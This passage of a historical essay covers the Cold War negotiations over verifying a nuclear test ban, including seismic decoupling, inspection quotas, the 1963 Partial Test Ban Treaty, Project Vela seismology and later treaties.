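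The group also failed to agree on which events should qualify for inspection. The Americans objected that the Soviet criteria would have classed Logan and Blanca as earthquakes, and Fedorov objected that the American criteria would leave most recorded events under suspicion. The scientists agreed only on a list of possible technical improvements, and each delegation attached its own conclusions to it.

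### Decoupling

By then, most of the American delegates were more worried about decoupling than about Hardtack II. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, opposed a test ban. After the 1958 conference he had asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, to think of ways to cheat on one. They came up with several fanciful schemes. Latter, of RAND, then went back to an idea that Hans Bethe had dismissed at the conference and found that Bethe's calculation did not cover every case.

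An explosion in close contact with rock crushes and permanently deforms it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure drops enough before reaching the walls that the rock springs back instead of breaking, and much less of the energy goes into the seismic wave. Latter calculated that such a cavity could make the signal up to 300 times smaller.

By the later Nevada formula, a 20-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.0. Decoupling that reduced the height of the seismic waves tenfold would lower the magnitude to about 4.0, which the Geneva network would still have detected, though among many more earthquakes. A 300-fold reduction would lower it to about 2.5, below the magnitude of about 3 that the network could probably have monitored.

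The Berkner panel's published findings mentioned a reduction by a factor of "ten or more". Richards and Zavales read this as less pessimistic than Latter's view. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the participants, call the figure grossly misleading, because Latter had told the panel the factor was 300 and Bethe had estimated 700. They suggest the panel was cautious because nobody had yet tested the theory.

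The decoupling theory remained secret for most of 1959, partly because officials did not want to tell the Soviet Union how to cheat. The secrecy distorted the public debate, because critics whose real concern was decoupling had to argue from the Hardtack II data instead, and supporters of a ban could not respond to a concern they had not heard.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory to Technical Working Group 2 in December. Bethe, who supported a test ban, later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists at first replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. After several meetings, they accepted the theory but denied that anyone had shown it to work in practice.

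British scientists had already set off small charges of TNT in cavities that summer, and their results tended to support Latter. Project Cowboy, a larger American series of chemical explosions, began the day before the working group broke up. It confirmed that decoupling worked but indicated a factor below 300. Romney was still using 200 when he testified to Congress in 1963. In 1966 the United States tested decoupling with a small nuclear device, in a test called Sterling, and measured a factor of about 70. That lowers the magnitude by about 1.8, so the 20-kiloton explosion in the example would register at a little over 3, near the limit of what the Geneva network could have monitored.

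### The bootlegger and the police

Teller thought decoupling illustrated a general rule. He compared a test ban to Prohibition and wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage". A treaty fixes the control system in advance, while the cheater can keep looking for a way around it and needs to find only one. He also thought a dictatorship could keep a test secret, whereas in the United States so many people would have to cooperate that someone would reveal it.

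The usual reply was that a method that works in theory may be very hard to carry out. A cheater would have to dig a huge cavity without anyone noticing, keep the radioactive debris underground and trust that the rock would behave as predicted. The American government's experience supports this. In 1962 it planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, which it expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and construction had not begun, even though it had no need to hide the work. For the Sterling test it instead used the cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, which had been large enough for distant seismometers to record.

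This shows that decoupling was expensive and slow, but not that it was impossible for a determined government. Teller's opponents did not need it to be impossible, because they argued that a government would not cheat if it stood a fair chance of being caught and had little to gain. Burr and Montford report that Christian Herter, who became Secretary of State in 1959, would have settled for an imperfect system on these grounds, while conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. Inspections were supposed to provide much of the deterrence, but inspectors could only go where seismometers had detected something, and seismometers might not detect a well-decoupled test.

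### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who has studied why disputes like this one are so hard to settle, argues that technical evidence limits how large the risk of undetected cheating can plausibly be, but political actors decide how much of that risk to tolerate (summarised in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley gives decoupling as one example. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could choose the assumptions that supported its policy. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher also finds that the assumptions about verification that have dominated American policy have made stable agreements on test limits harder to reach.

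The papers for the meeting of 30 December 1958 support her. The President's science advisers listed five possible responses to the same data:

- ban only tests in the atmosphere
- improve the network
- use inspections more effectively
- allow underground tests below a threshold
- give up on a ban

They wrote that the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 20 kilotons, depending on the agreement's aims and how much risk the government would accept. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the treaty to prohibit only tests that instruments could detect and identify, which would have meant starting with a ban on atmospheric tests. This position turned version 2 of the claim that verification must come first into a policy. It also suited the commission, which could have kept testing its weapons underground.

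The behaviour of the ban's opponents supports the same conclusion. Until January 1959 the United States had insisted that a test ban could last only if other kinds of disarmament progressed. It dropped this condition two weeks after presenting the new data. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission did not object strongly because they no longer expected an adequate treaty anyway.

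Yet in 1959 the scientists could not agree on the limits of the risk, and their estimates differed in the directions that their governments preferred. Politics affected the measurement of the risk as well as the decision about how much to accept. Gallagher's division of labour, at least in Daley's summary, does not quite fit this episode, because it implies that scientists can first establish the limits and leave governments to choose within them.

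The evidence did sometimes overcome political preferences. Bethe wanted a test ban, yet he accepted Latter's theory almost at once, although it damaged the case for one. The Soviet scientists eventually conceded it too. They and Bethe could check Latter's calculation, whereas the number of small Soviet earthquakes was largely guesswork.

Even with better data, the American government would still have had to decide what it was willing to risk. Jacobson and Stein conclude that Washington pressed for Technical Working Group 2 partly because its officials could not agree on this. Those who wanted a comprehensive ban hoped the scientists would find a solution, while those who opposed one expected a disagreement that would justify a partial ban or an end to the talks.

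## The dispute over on-site inspections

Inspections were meant to identify events that seismometers could not and to deter secret tests. Deterrence does not require inspectors to visit every suspicious site. In March 1959 Herter, then acting Secretary of State, told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", according to a record that Burr and Montford summarise. That standard left room to bargain over how many visits were enough.

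### How an inspection would have worked

Negotiators had to agree on which tremors qualified for an on-site inspection. In February 1960 Tsarapkin proposed rules for a trial period of two to three years. An event would qualify if the stations could place it within an area of 200 square kilometres (a circle with a radius of about 8 km). The rules excluded events more than 60 km deep, far below the reach of any drill, as well as aftershocks, foreshocks, and events under the ocean that produced no sound waves in the water. The American criteria of January 1963 were similar, so by then the two sides disagreed much less about which events should qualify than they had in Technical Working Group 2.

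The two sides disagreed more about who would choose among the qualifying events. The United States set out its plan in a paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. An international official would certify which events met the criteria. The United States and Britain would then choose which certified Soviet events to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose among those on American and British territory. The host could not object until the other side had used up its annual quota of inspections. In 1962 eight neutral countries had suggested letting an international commission choose instead, but the Western powers refused.

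The inspectors would fly low over the area, search it on foot and drill if necessary, while observers from the host country watched. In 1961 the United States had proposed a search area of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming there would be 19 internationally staffed stations in the Soviet Union. With only a few automatic stations planned, it now wanted 700 to 800, because the location of a seismic event would be less certain. To have fewer foreign stations, the Soviet government would therefore have had to let inspectors search more land.

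The Americans offered two ways of forming the team. In the first, half the members, including the leader, would be American or British, and the other half would come from countries aligned with neither side. In the second, the international official would pick people from any country except the host.

### The Gnome test

The Gnome explosion of December 1961 also tested how well seismologists could locate an event, because they knew its true position. Richards and Zavales report that the location calculated from seismic records was far enough off to put the real site outside the 200 square kilometres that Tsarapkin's rules would have opened to inspectors. The calculated depth was about 130 km, instead of 350 metres. That error alone would have ruled out an inspection, since the rules treated anything below 60 km as an earthquake.

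The errors arose because analysts locate an event from wave arrival times and must assume how fast the waves travel. The Gnome records showed that the speed in the Earth's crust varies from region to region. P-waves just below the crust travel about 8 km a second, so a wave that arrives one second early makes the source seem about 8 km closer to that station than it is, an error as large as the radius of the inspection area. Errors at different stations partly cancel if the stations surround the source, but not if most of them lie on one side.

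Analysts can correct for the local speed of seismic waves once they have recorded an explosion at a known place nearby. This does not help in a region where nobody has set off such an explosion, and a cheater could choose to test there. A larger search area would also allow for the error in the estimated location, but would expose more of the host's territory to inspectors.

### From a veto to a quota

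The Soviet Union demanded a veto over inspections. The United States thought this would make them worthless, because a government that had just carried out a secret test could block the visit. The West demanded automatic inspections and set no limit on their number.

A quota dealt with both problems. Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower on 15 May 1959 that if governments fixed a number of visits in advance, the commission would not have to vote on each one. He did not name a figure but thought that "no large number would be necessary", since the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The American government discussed 100 inspections a year that June and eventually accepted a quota too, after which the dispute was mostly about its size.

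| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no figure given | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

It is not entirely clear how the United States arrived at its figure of 20 inspections a year. Richards and Zavales say it was 30 per cent of the unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75, while Burr and Montford say 20 per cent. These percentages imply about 67 and 100 unidentified events a year, so either the estimates at the time were rough or officials had settled on 20 first.

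In January 1963 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations. Foster complained that since 1959 the Americans had halved the number of inspections they demanded, while the Soviet Union had never accepted more than three. Fedorenko replied that if the Americans could halve their number, the original number had been unfounded. Tsarapkin added that the Soviet Union had also changed its position, since a year earlier it had offered no inspections.

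Both sides were partly right. The number of inspections the United States asked for had fallen partly because research had lowered the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes, so the reduction did not show that the earlier figure was arbitrary. But when Fedorenko asked how much a given number of automatic stations would reduce the quota, Foster doubted there was an exact relationship and said political judgements were also involved.

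Foster also wanted to settle the procedures before the number of inspections, because a government could use the procedures to block inspections it had agreed to. The Soviet negotiators wanted to settle the number first. Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to accept five, but the Soviet side would discuss only two or three.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

The talks had also begun with an apparent misunderstanding about how many inspections the United States would accept. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept two or three a year. He believed that on 30 October Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

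Dean gave his own version in a letter to Foster of 23 February 1963, which survives in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). He wrote that Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and that he answered "emphatically no". He added that Moscow would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted the principle of obligatory inspection.

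Dean and Kuznetsov met again in November. Kuznetsov read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev demanded a maximum of two or three "invitational" inspections, which left it unclear whether inspectors would have a right to come. He also reminded Dean of his earlier mention of a "small" number. To explain what he had meant by small, Dean said that Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 unidentified events a year in their country, while American scientists thought there were more. One inspection for every five events would give 12 inspections for 60 events and 20 for 100. Dean said that research might reduce the number of inspections to about eight to ten. Kuznetsov replied that in that case there could be no agreement.

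The Soviet versions do not quite match. Khrushchev's figure was two to four inspections, but in February Kuznetsov told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had offered three inspections and three automatic stations. Dean wrote his account months later and had good reason to deny making an unauthorized concession. Burr and Montford note that no American record of the October conversation exists, although the interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported Dean's account. An honest misunderstanding is plausible, since Dean had apparently called the number of inspections small without giving a figure, and the only low figure anyone had mentioned was Kuznetsov's own.

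Whatever Dean said, Khrushchev's letter suggests that he thought he was accepting an American figure. He then received a reply asking for about three times as many inspections. On 7 January he wrote back that he considered inspections unnecessary and was offering two or three only for the sake of an agreement. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

### Black boxes

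In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations inside each country as another way to reduce the need for visits. They made the proposal at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings of scientists on arms control. The seals on the stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", would stop the host government from falsifying the records, which the Western experts had feared in 1958.

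The American design had two sets of seismometers, one for rapid vibrations and one for slow ones, each recording movement in three directions. It also had a clock, a means of calibration and enough storage for two or three months of data. Foreign couriers would collect the records every couple of months. That would be too late to be much help in deciding whether to send inspectors promptly, but the records could reveal whether the host had tampered with the data from its own staffed stations. Washington expected the boxes in the United States to be used mainly for this check, and suggested placing most of them beside existing American observatories.

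The Soviet Union wanted the boxes to make inspections largely unnecessary, but American officials doubted that they could. Kennedy wrote that the three sites Khrushchev had proposed were outside the most active earthquake zones. Boxes there would help detect tremors but do less to identify them as earthquakes. For that he wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, though he thought that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan could replace some of them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three sites.

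Kennedy also discounted the scientists' endorsement, because none of the Americans who signed it was a seismologist or spoke for the government. By the end of January 1963, the United States thought it might need as few as seven boxes in the Soviet Union, but Moscow still offered three. Foster told the Soviet negotiators that this gap worried him less than the one over inspections.

### What a quota could catch

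The value of a quota depends on how many unidentified events there are and how many of them are tests. Suppose that there are N events in a year, that k of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit q events chosen at random. There are C(N, q) possible selections, where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from N. Of these, C(N−k, q) contain no tests. The chance of visiting at least one test is therefore

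1 − C(N−k, q) / C(N, q).

If there were 60 events, the Soviet scientists' figure, and five of them were tests, twelve inspections would have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one test, seven a 47 per cent chance and three a 23 per cent chance. In practice three inspections might count as only two, because, as Foster and Dean both pointed out, the United States would have to keep one in reserve until late in the year. Otherwise the Soviet Union could test freely once the quota ran out.

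At the time many people thought the gap between seven inspections and three was trivial. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, an editorial of March 1963, argued that it could make no qualitative difference to either country. With 60 events, seven inspections instead of three would have raised the chance of visiting the site of any one test from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. The difference would have mattered less to a government that needed only one test, since even seven inspections would probably have missed it.

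The result changes if there are fewer unidentified events. In August 1962 the new seismic research suggested there would be only 10 to 15 such events a year in the Soviet Union. Inspecting three of 15 events would keep Dean's ratio of one in five. If five of the 15 were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 74 per cent, slightly better than with 12 inspections of 60 events. The Soviet offer therefore looks adequate by Dean's rule.

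But the estimate of 10 to 15 covered only events of magnitude 4.75 or more, and the treaty the United States was now proposing would have banned smaller tests too. The same research put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes at about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 170 above magnitude 4.0. If the same share remained unidentified at the lower magnitude, there would be about 43 to 64 unidentified events a year. The share would probably be higher, because weak signals are harder to read. Three inspections would then cover at best about one event in 14. The Soviet figure of three was adequate for a treaty with a threshold at 4.75, which the Soviet Union had accepted in principle in 1960, but much less adequate for the full ban that both governments now said they wanted.

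Inspectors could probably do better than choosing events at random. In 1959 the statistician John Tukey was already working on how to choose inspections well, and officials expected intelligence reports to help. If the reports narrowed the 60 events to 20 that still included all five tests, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one test.

But the calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a test when they visit one. Harold Brown wrote in December 1959 that on-site inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors found proof at half the test sites they visited, the 69 per cent chance with 12 inspections would fall to 41 per cent. A larger quota also would not have helped to catch well-decoupled tests.

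### Spies and weakness

Soviet officials said that inspectors would be spies, and the United States had given them some reason to think so. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Soviet territory in May 1960, and in 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the West. American leaders also hoped to learn about more than nuclear tests from inspections. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how important it was to the "Free World" to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

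Khrushchev was probably more worried that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. In his memoirs he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1962, after five hours with Khrushchev, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about hiding "his relative weakness". In the same report, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none.

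Yet in the same conversation Khrushchev told Thompson that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were. If he believed this, he had little reason to fear that inspectors looking for test sites would reveal much about his missiles. Ten searches of 750 square kilometres each would also have covered only about 0.03 per cent of Soviet territory. The Americans offered to let the host country control the inspectors' journey, and in 1962 they proposed to hold most inspections in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes. Kennedy conceded that an unexplained tremor might occur near a sensitive military site, but thought the two governments could make arrangements for this.

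The Soviet Union was therefore guarding a real secret, but ten inspections a year would probably have exposed it only slightly more than three. Khrushchev may still have seen three as a symbolic concession and ten as the start of something he could not control. When Western negotiators offered further safeguards against spying in July 1963, he compared the negotiators to a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. He then withdrew his offer of inspections.

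### Assurance and exposure

A state can usually overcome mistrust by allowing inspections, but inspections may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk has prevented arms control far more often than mistrust alone.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access that the first state would rather comply than risk being caught, and it needs more if cheating would quickly bring a large advantage. But the access must reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, so the first state can safely allow less if other secrets lie close to what the inspectors need to see. An agreement that depends on access is possible only if the access needed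 does not exceed what the first state can safely allow. If the monitoring state can detect cheating well enough with its own instruments, it needs no access and this constraint does not apply.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on several Cold War negotiations. In a case much like Khrushchev's, the British Admiralty opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they might show how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Naval treaties had succeeded because spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships without inspectors.

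The theory fits the outcome of the test ban talks well, though they are not among its main Cold War cases. The 1963 treaty covered only the environments that each side could monitor from outside, and left out underground tests, for which the West demanded inspections.

The theory fits the bargaining less well. By early 1963 Washington would have settled for five inspections and Moscow had offered three. The theory could explain the failure only if the United States needed a fifth inspection for its security and the Soviet Union could not safely accept a fourth. Neither government showed that this was so, and Foster admitted that the American number rested partly on political judgement. The theory also assumes that enough access would guarantee the discovery of cheating. This was doubtful for underground tests, since inspectors needed a seismic signal to know where to go and might still find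 nothing there.

Other scholars object that the theory explains too little about what governments want. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that states negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. Defense Secretary McNamara made much the same argument to Kennedy in 1962, advising that a full test ban would probably favour the United States because it was already ahead in smaller, more efficient weapons. This argument works only if both sides can accept the resulting balance, and the Soviet Union had less reason to accept one that preserved an American lead.

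Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible when one side wants stability and the other wants to overturn it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more modestly that one should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could prove compliance. The test ban talks support Weisiger's argument better than Trachtenberg's. The rivals did reach an agreement in 1963, but each had also negotiated partly to influence world opinion.

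Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between assurance and exposure by designing inspections that reveal less. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) recommends verification that is intrusive enough to catch cheating in time without becoming intelligence collection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 partly achieved this. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. Foster's 1963 proposals for search areas, escorts and restricted sites had a similar purpose, but Soviet negotiators never discussed them in detail.

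### The Senate and the Joint Chiefs

A full ban also faced strong opposition in Washington, where it needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In January 1963 Teller told influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. A Republican committee under Representative Craig Hosmer attacked Kennedy's position, as did conservative Democrats. By June the administration was reluctant even to publish its latest draft of a full ban because it feared a public clash with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Richards and Zavales conclude that a full ban would not have had enough support in Congress even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections.

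Coe and Vaynman answer such explanations by arguing that domestic opponents have influence mainly because the other side refuses the access that would reassure them. This may be true of some senators, who objected that seven inspections were too few. But it does not explain the opposition of the Joint Chiefs. They wrote in April 1963 that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". No number of inspections could have met that objection, because the Chiefs wanted to keep testing. When they endorsed the partial treaty that August, one of their conditions was an aggressive programme of underground tests, which a full ban would have outlawed.

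Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, Kennedy would probably have failed to get a full ban through the Senate in 1963. The Joint Chiefs would have had to testify, and Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed the treaty. Kennedy might have changed some minds with a signed treaty in hand, and McNamara was ready to argue that the country would be safer with a ban than without one. Khrushchev's refusal to go beyond three inspections is on record, but the Senate never voted on a full ban, so its refusal is a prediction.

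## The 1963 treaty and the better seismology that followed

The dispute over inspections concerned only underground tests, so governments could avoid it by leaving those tests legal. Eisenhower proposed this in April 1959, offering a ban on tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev refused, arguing that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space, and that instruments could monitor every kind of test. Washington made similar offers in 1961 and 1962, but Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev would not consider the idea until late spring 1963.

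### The Moscow talks

The instruments for detecting tests in the air were already good in 1959, and over the next four years the politics changed more than the instruments did. The nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year, radioactivity rose worldwide, and some scientists warned that iodine-131 might make milk unsafe. The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened the American and Soviet governments. Kennedy also wanted to keep other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling with the Chinese leaders, and the American envoy Averell Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate them.

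In a June 1963 speech at American University, Kennedy called for easing Cold War tensions. Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he announced that he would accept a partial ban, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests.

Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to try for a full ban and settle for a partial one. The talks opened on 15 July. The Americans had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, but Soviet officials said theirs were all out of Moscow or otherwise unavailable. Within days the negotiators gave up on a full ban and turned to a short draft the West had submitted in August 1962. They agreed on a text by 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

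The Partial Test Ban prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also prohibits any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory, so that a government cannot cover a surface test with a little earth and claim it was underground. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests.

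### A treaty without a verification clause

None of the treaty's five articles mentions verification. The negotiators assumed each side could rely on its own instruments. For tests in the air and under water, each side could sample debris and listen for explosions from outside the other's territory, using methods that scientists from both sides had mostly agreed on in 1958.

The assumption was weaker for space. In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that the United States could adequately detect tests in the atmosphere and under water, but would have difficulty detecting them in outer space or inland waters. To detect tests in space, the United States built the Vela satellites, as part of the same research project as the new work in seismology. They carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. X-rays carry off most of the energy of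 a nuclear explosion in space, and there is no air to absorb them, so a satellite can detect them from very far away. The first pair went into orbit in October 1963, two months after the signing, so the United States agreed to ban tests in space before it had its main instrument for detecting them, although it knew that the satellites were nearly ready.

Later Vela satellites also monitored the atmosphere for the double flash of light that a nuclear explosion makes. In September 1979 one of them recorded such a flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, many intelligence analysts thought it was, and no government has admitted to a test. Even in environments that seemed easy to monitor, detecting an event did not always establish what it was or who caused it.

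### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support the treaty before the Senate. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, named four conditions:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories and research programmes
- the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of monitoring the treaty and detecting violations

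Only the last condition concerned verification, while the others protected weapons development. Kennedy accepted all four, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also made his support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests.

The military got that programme, and over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to restrain the superpowers' weapons. France and China refused to sign and continued to test in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

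### Project Vela

The many underground tests gave seismologists a large supply of explosions to study, which they had lacked in 1958, and Project Vela gave them the instruments to study them. Before Vela, observatories used different seismographs and rarely shared their paper records. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the Logan and Blanca explosions had calibrated their instruments well enough to measure a magnitude.

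Vela paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which soon had about 125 stations, most outside the United States. The stations all recorded continuously in the same format, so an analyst could compare the height of a wave in one country with its height in another. The network also recorded the world's earthquakes, and its data helped establish plate tectonics.

It proved useful for monitoring almost at once. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, with a magnitude of about 4.8. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden detected it. The yield was only about 3 kilotons, according to the later formula for that test site. Other Vela research found that placing a seismometer in a deep borehole improved its signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times.

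### Surface waves against body waves

The 1958 experts had relied on first motion. Vela researchers found that analysts often could not read it, because the P-wave tends to grow gradually out of the noise. The method that worked compares two kinds of wave from the same event.

Body waves, which include the P-wave, travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the ground. At long distances, body waves vibrate about 0.5 to 5 times a second, and surface waves about once every 20 seconds. Seismologists compute a separate magnitude from each, called mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. An explosion is over almost instantly and takes place in a small volume of rock. An earthquake of the same mb involves slip along a much larger fault surface and usually lasts longer, so it produces more of the slow surface waves and has a higher Ms.

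Brune and other seismologists published early evidence for this in June 1963, a few weeks before the Moscow talks. They compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions whose short-period waves were of similar size. Most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. Researchers then measured a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9 for an American underground test in the Aleutian Islands. An earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times (10^2.2) smaller. Two of the researchers later used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

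The difference is usually much smaller than in the Aleutian case. In a comparison of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, completed in 1971, the two groups lay on average 0.8 magnitude units apart, so an earthquake's surface waves were about six times larger than an explosion's. Most importantly, the groups did not overlap, even below mb 4. If they had overlapped at low magnitudes, seismologists could not have used surface waves to reliably tell small explosions from small earthquakes.

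This method uses the largest waves instead of the faintest and does not require stations on every side of the event. A small explosion's surface waves may be too weak to measure, but failing to detect them is still evidence of an explosion if an earthquake with the same mb would have made surface waves the station could have recorded.

The method also fails for deep earthquakes, which produce weak surface waves too, but analysts can rule these out by their depth. Lynn Sykes and colleagues showed in 1983 that 90 per cent of events with an mb of at least 4.5 were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, so analysts could classify them as earthquakes on that basis alone. Comparing Ms with mb identified all of the rest. If there are about 7,500 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, about 2,400 should be above 4.5, and only some 240 of these would need the comparison.

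### Was seismology good enough by 1970?

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. By the formulas quoted earlier, an mb of 4.5 corresponds to about 5 kilotons in Nevada and little more than 1 kiloton at the Soviet site in East Kazakhstan. That level would have been enough to monitor the treaty the two sides discussed in 1960, which had a threshold of magnitude 4.75, although the network needed more stations around Eurasia.

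The case is less clear for the full ban that Washington was proposing by 1963. Richards and Zavales put the capability it wanted at about magnitude 4, and the only results that reached that low came from Nevada. Better identification also could not reveal a decoupled test too weak to detect. But the United States had argued for inspections mainly because nobody could tell hundreds of Soviet earthquakes from explosions, and that problem had almost disappeared.

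### The 1974 threshold treaty

Despite this progress, governments did not ban underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about 30 times the smallest yield that the network could identify in Nevada. Most weapons development could continue under that limit.

The 150-kiloton limit also required monitors to measure the size of explosions that nobody was hiding, so the differences between test sites mattered again. A 150-kiloton Soviet test in East Kazakhstan would have had a magnitude of 6.08, according to the formula later developed for that site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would have estimated a yield of about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviet Union had tested at three times the limit.

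American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate over this charge during the Reagan years. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site to calibrate its methods. The treaty entered into force in 1990. By then, each side had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin research institute SWP.

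### Preparing for a full ban

Scientists worked on how to monitor a full test ban long before diplomats seriously returned to negotiating one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. It tested its ideas in three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged measurements such as arrival times and wave heights. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waves, so analysts in other countries could check the measurements. The third began in 1995 and ran as a prototype of a permanent global system.

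Its design had about 50 stations, about 20 of them arrays of several seismometers. The designers expected it to locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. The 1958 experts had recommended a network with more than three times as many posts but expected it to do much less.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain briefly discussed a full ban again in the late 1970s, without success. Serious negotiations began only after the Cold War ended. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and President Clinton extended it, although the law would have allowed 15 more tests. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that in November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations, which began in January 1994. France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests first. The conference could act only by consensus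 and failed to reach it in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

The nuclear powers also had less need for tests by then. The United States had carried out 1,054 and the Soviet Union 715, and their scientists could use the results to check computer models of weapons. China had carried out only 45, with poorer instruments, so it gave up more. The treaty still allows experiments that do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the United States has carried out 34 since 1992. The Group of Scientific Experts' trials probably shortened the negotiations, because diplomats had a tested design to start from. But seismology in 1970 was already good enough to support a much stricter limit than the one governments chose in 1974.

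### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

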